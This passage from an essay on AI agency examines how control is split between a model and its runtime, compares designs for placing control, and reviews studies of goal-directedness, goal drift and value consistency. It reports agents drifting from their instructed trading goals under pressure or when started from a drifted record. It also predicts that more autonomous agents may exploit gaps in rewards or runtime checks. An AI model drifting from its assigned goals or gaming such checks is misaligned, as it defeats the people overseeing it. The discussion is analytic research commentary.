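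Developers of language models did this in the opposite order, first training a system to predict text and then attaching it to tools. The method works because people's writing already contains the results of their efforts to control things. A manual on repairing backups records what many engineers learned from their failures, so a model can start with knowledge that would otherwise take a lot of trial and error to gain.

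Text limits what the model can convey to the runtime, though. If the model's activations contain some doubt about whether a file is safe to delete, the runtime cannot respond to that doubt unless the model writes it down, whereas a person's doubt can slow her hand before she says anything. Descartes thought that the soul must be joined to the body more closely than a pilot is to a ship. By that comparison, a language model is connected to its runtime only as a pilot is to a ship.

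*The Cartesian Cut* does not conclude that AI agents need to resemble brains. Much of the brain's organisation may reflect its evolutionary history or limited energy supply, and nobody knows which parts are needed for the abilities AI agents still lack.

### Who decides what in one tool call

In the backup example, several things have to be settled before a single deletion takes place and the agent moves on:

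| What has to be settled | What settles it |
|---|---|
| That the backup should work again | The office worker |
| Which tools are available, and how the text describes them | The runtime, as its developers wrote it |
| Whether to delete temporary files or try something else | The model |
| Whether the command may run | The runtime's permissions, and the worker if they require approval |
| What the command does to the disk | The computer's operating system |
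| How much of the result to add to the text | The runtime |
| What the result means for the next step | The model |
| When to stop | The model, by giving a final reply, or the runtime, by reaching a limit |

The model helps determine only three of these eight matters, but they include the ones that depend on why the backup failed. The runtime would check the permissions for a deletion in the same way whether the deletion would fix the backup or ruin it. If "deciding" means choosing a step for its effect on the goal, nearly all of the deciding happens in the model.

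The runtime still strongly influences what the model selects. If it shortens a long error report and leaves out the line about an expired password, the model will probably keep deleting files. *The Cartesian Cut* calls this kind of dependence "wrapper sensitivity" and says that even small changes in the format of instructions or notes can substantially change what an agent does. A model may therefore seem less able than it is until somebody improves the software around it.

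Experiments can separate the contributions of the model and the runtime by changing one and keeping the other fixed. In ACED, the test with the faulty greenhouse, scores differed greatly between models, but GPT-6 Astra also did better when it could see its whole history. So neither the model nor the runtime fully explains the result, and a claim about what "the model" can do is usually about a model in a particular runtime.

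Something in the arrangement may still be acting. People also rely on diaries to remember things and on alarm clocks to know when to stop. But a person decides to use the diary, can tell when it is wrong and can usually manage without it for a few hours. A model's only memory of its earlier steps is the text that the runtime supplies.

### Three ways to place control

*The Cartesian Cut* describes three designs and predicts what each would cost.

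| Design | Where control lies | Expected advantage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | With people and institutions | Useful plans, checks and advice without independent action | Bad advice, persuasion and people's overreliance |
| Cartesian agents | Divided between the model and the runtime | Quick to build, easy to record and restrict | Sensitivity to the runtime, a narrow channel and errors that build up |
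| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the learned system | Better recovery when conditions change | Harder to build, inspect and restrict |

A limited version of the backup agent would diagnose the fault and leave the worker to type the commands. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a similar system, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate its own uncertainty without acting. People would nominally be in control, but a worker who has seen 50 good recommendations may follow the next one without reading it, and the system would then control the computer through her.

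An integrated agent would learn what to remember, when to look for more information and when to stop. MuZero and Dreamer, two programs that learned to play games, already work partly like this. They learn a model of how the game responds to their moves and use it to choose their next move. Doing the same in an office or a kitchen requires varied records of real actions and their results, which are expensive to collect. People would also have fewer points at which to check or stop such an agent, because its rule for stopping would be somewhere in its weights rather than in a line of code.

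These designs overlap. When developers train a model on many attempts to use tools, the model learns when to retry and when to give up, so its weights take over some of what the runtime used to control. *The Cartesian Cut* predicts that this shift will continue unless people deliberately resist it. Agents would then depend less on the details of their runtimes, but they might also learn to exploit gaps in the reward or in the runtime's checks instead of doing what people wanted.

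These are plausible predictions rather than measurements. Early signs would be easy to look for, since an agent with more internal control should be less affected by changes to its runtime. Such an agent would be organised more like a person, but it would not therefore have a stake in its own survival or any goals that nobody gave it.

### Whether agents pursue the goals they have

An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Tom Everitt and colleagues separated these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models tasks with imaginary blocks, in which a model might have to measure the blocks, work out how best to stack them and carry out the plan. They tested the component skills separately, and used the results to predict how well each model would do if it made full use of its abilities.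 Roughly, their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

Suppose random choices build a tower 10 units high, and a model that should be able to reach 20 reaches 17. The model gained 7 of the 10 units possible above the random result, so its goal-directedness is 0.7. A weaker model that could reach only 14, and did, would score 1. The score therefore measures something like effort, separately from skill.

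Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their abilities. A model's score was fairly consistent from task to task, and prompts that encouraged it to try harder made only a moderate difference. The agents in CausaLab that left half of their experiments unused may have had a similar weakness. Newer models, with more training on long tasks, could well score higher. A score below 1 is not evidence against agency, because people do not always try their hardest either. But people usually hold back because they would rather do something else, and nothing in the block tasks suggests that the models were pursuing another goal.

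An agent that pursues a goal may not keep to it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version, but every model drifted to some extent. As the text got longer, agents became more likely to continue the patterns already in it, and this tended to go along with drift. For example, an agent that has bought the same kind of stock many times may buy it again to continue the pattern, even when its instructions call for something else.

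In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Achyutha Menon and colleagues tested newer models in the same trading simulation. These models mostly resisted the pressure, but many continued to drift when the researchers started them from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

This second result is more informative about agency. A person who takes over a colleague's job can read the file, see that the colleague had stopped following the instructions, and start following them again. Bratman's planner resists reconsidering an intention because she has settled the matter, but many of the models seem to have treated whatever the record showed as settled. They kept to a goal well as long as their own earlier behaviour agreed with it. A plan requires some of this consistency, but when things have gone wrong, the ability to return to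 the goal matters more.

### Whether their preferences are consistent

If a system has goals of its own, its choices should be consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should not prefer water to tea. Choosing between each pair of the three drinks can produce eight sets of preferences. Two of these are circular, so a system that chose by tossing a coin would have circular preferences 25 per cent of the time.

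In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of possible outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, and the largest had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the models had developed something like value systems that nobody had deliberately given them.

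Other work makes this less certain. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about values changed a great deal with the format of the questions. A model can rank outcomes without circular preferences in one format and still rank them differently in another. People's survey answers also depend on the wording, but a person who cares about something usually shows it in several ways, including by what she gives up for it, while a model choosing between written outcomes gives up nothing.

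Consistent preferences are also weak evidence that an agent has ends of its own, because even very simple systems can have them. A thermostat set to 20°C always "prefers" a temperature closer to 20°C, and its preferences never form a cycle. An agent's preferences would be strong evidence only if they also stayed the same when the wording changed and guided what the agent did during long tasks.

### Who sets the ends

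OpenAI uses its agents heavily in its own research, so it is a good place to look for agents that choose what to work on. But in a September 2026 post about this work, the company said that "people still set our research priorities", and in a later update it described people as "a core part of the AI research loop". Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own systems, and it has commercial reasons to make its agents look capable and political reasons to make its staff look in charge.

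METR, an outside evaluator, found a similar limit in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Training works best on tasks where software can check the answer, which excludes judging whether a research question is worth asking.

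Having poor judgement about ends is different from having no ends of one's own. A person with bad taste in research questions still has questions of her own. Current agents have both limitations, because people supply the purpose and then find that the agent has only a weak sense of what would serve it.

### Agency as a social arrangement

If the worker sets the goal, the developers write the permissions and the model picks the steps, one could conclude that agency doesn't belong to any of them separately. Timaite and Castelle (2025) go further in *Agents without Agency*, arguing that agency is always a status that people give one another, and sometimes other things, in particular social settings, rather than a property that an individual has more or less of. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask how much agency a model has, and the idea of an agential profile is mistaken too.

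Timaite and Castelle use a framework from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame the behaviour, and that one has rights and duties to act and to give reasons. Timaite and Castelle apply this framework to six influential definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six include control and composition. Five leave out accountability, and the sixth, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes only the obligation part of it.

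Their practical worry is that if people come to see an AI product as an agent, the company that sold it can blame the product itself when it fails. They would rather have regulators decide which systems may act, in which settings, and who is answerable for them, as California has done by both granting and withdrawing permission for self-driving cars. They test whether anyone really treats AI agents as accountable by asking whether you would give one a gift and expect something in return.

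This account explains responsibility well, and responsibility is part of human-like agency. As an account of all agency, it has trouble with cases where people get the status wrong. Slave-owning societies denied enslaved people rights and standing, but enslaved people still acted, planned and resisted, so their agency could not have come from a status that others could withhold. People can also grant the status by mistake, as Weizenbaum's secretary did when she wanted privacy with a 200-line program. Who is watching the backup agent, and what they call it, also has no effect on whether it changes its approach when a command fails.

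People and software set goals and limits for a model's choices, but that is not enough to show that the model, or the agent built on it, does not act. Employees share control of their work too. An employer tells a clerk what to do, gives her a computer with limited permissions, requires a second signature for large payments and decides when the office closes. If she makes a costly mistake at work, the employer often has to pay for it. People still think of the clerk as acting, and not only the company.

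The comparison also shows what the agent lacks. The clerk took the job for her own reasons and can leave it. If her manager asks on Monday why she deleted a file on Friday, she can remember and be more careful next time, whereas an AI agent has only what the runtime saved. She can also lose her wages or her reputation. Timaite and Castelle cite legal work that calls an AI agent "inherently insolvent" because it owns nothing that could pay for the damage it causes.
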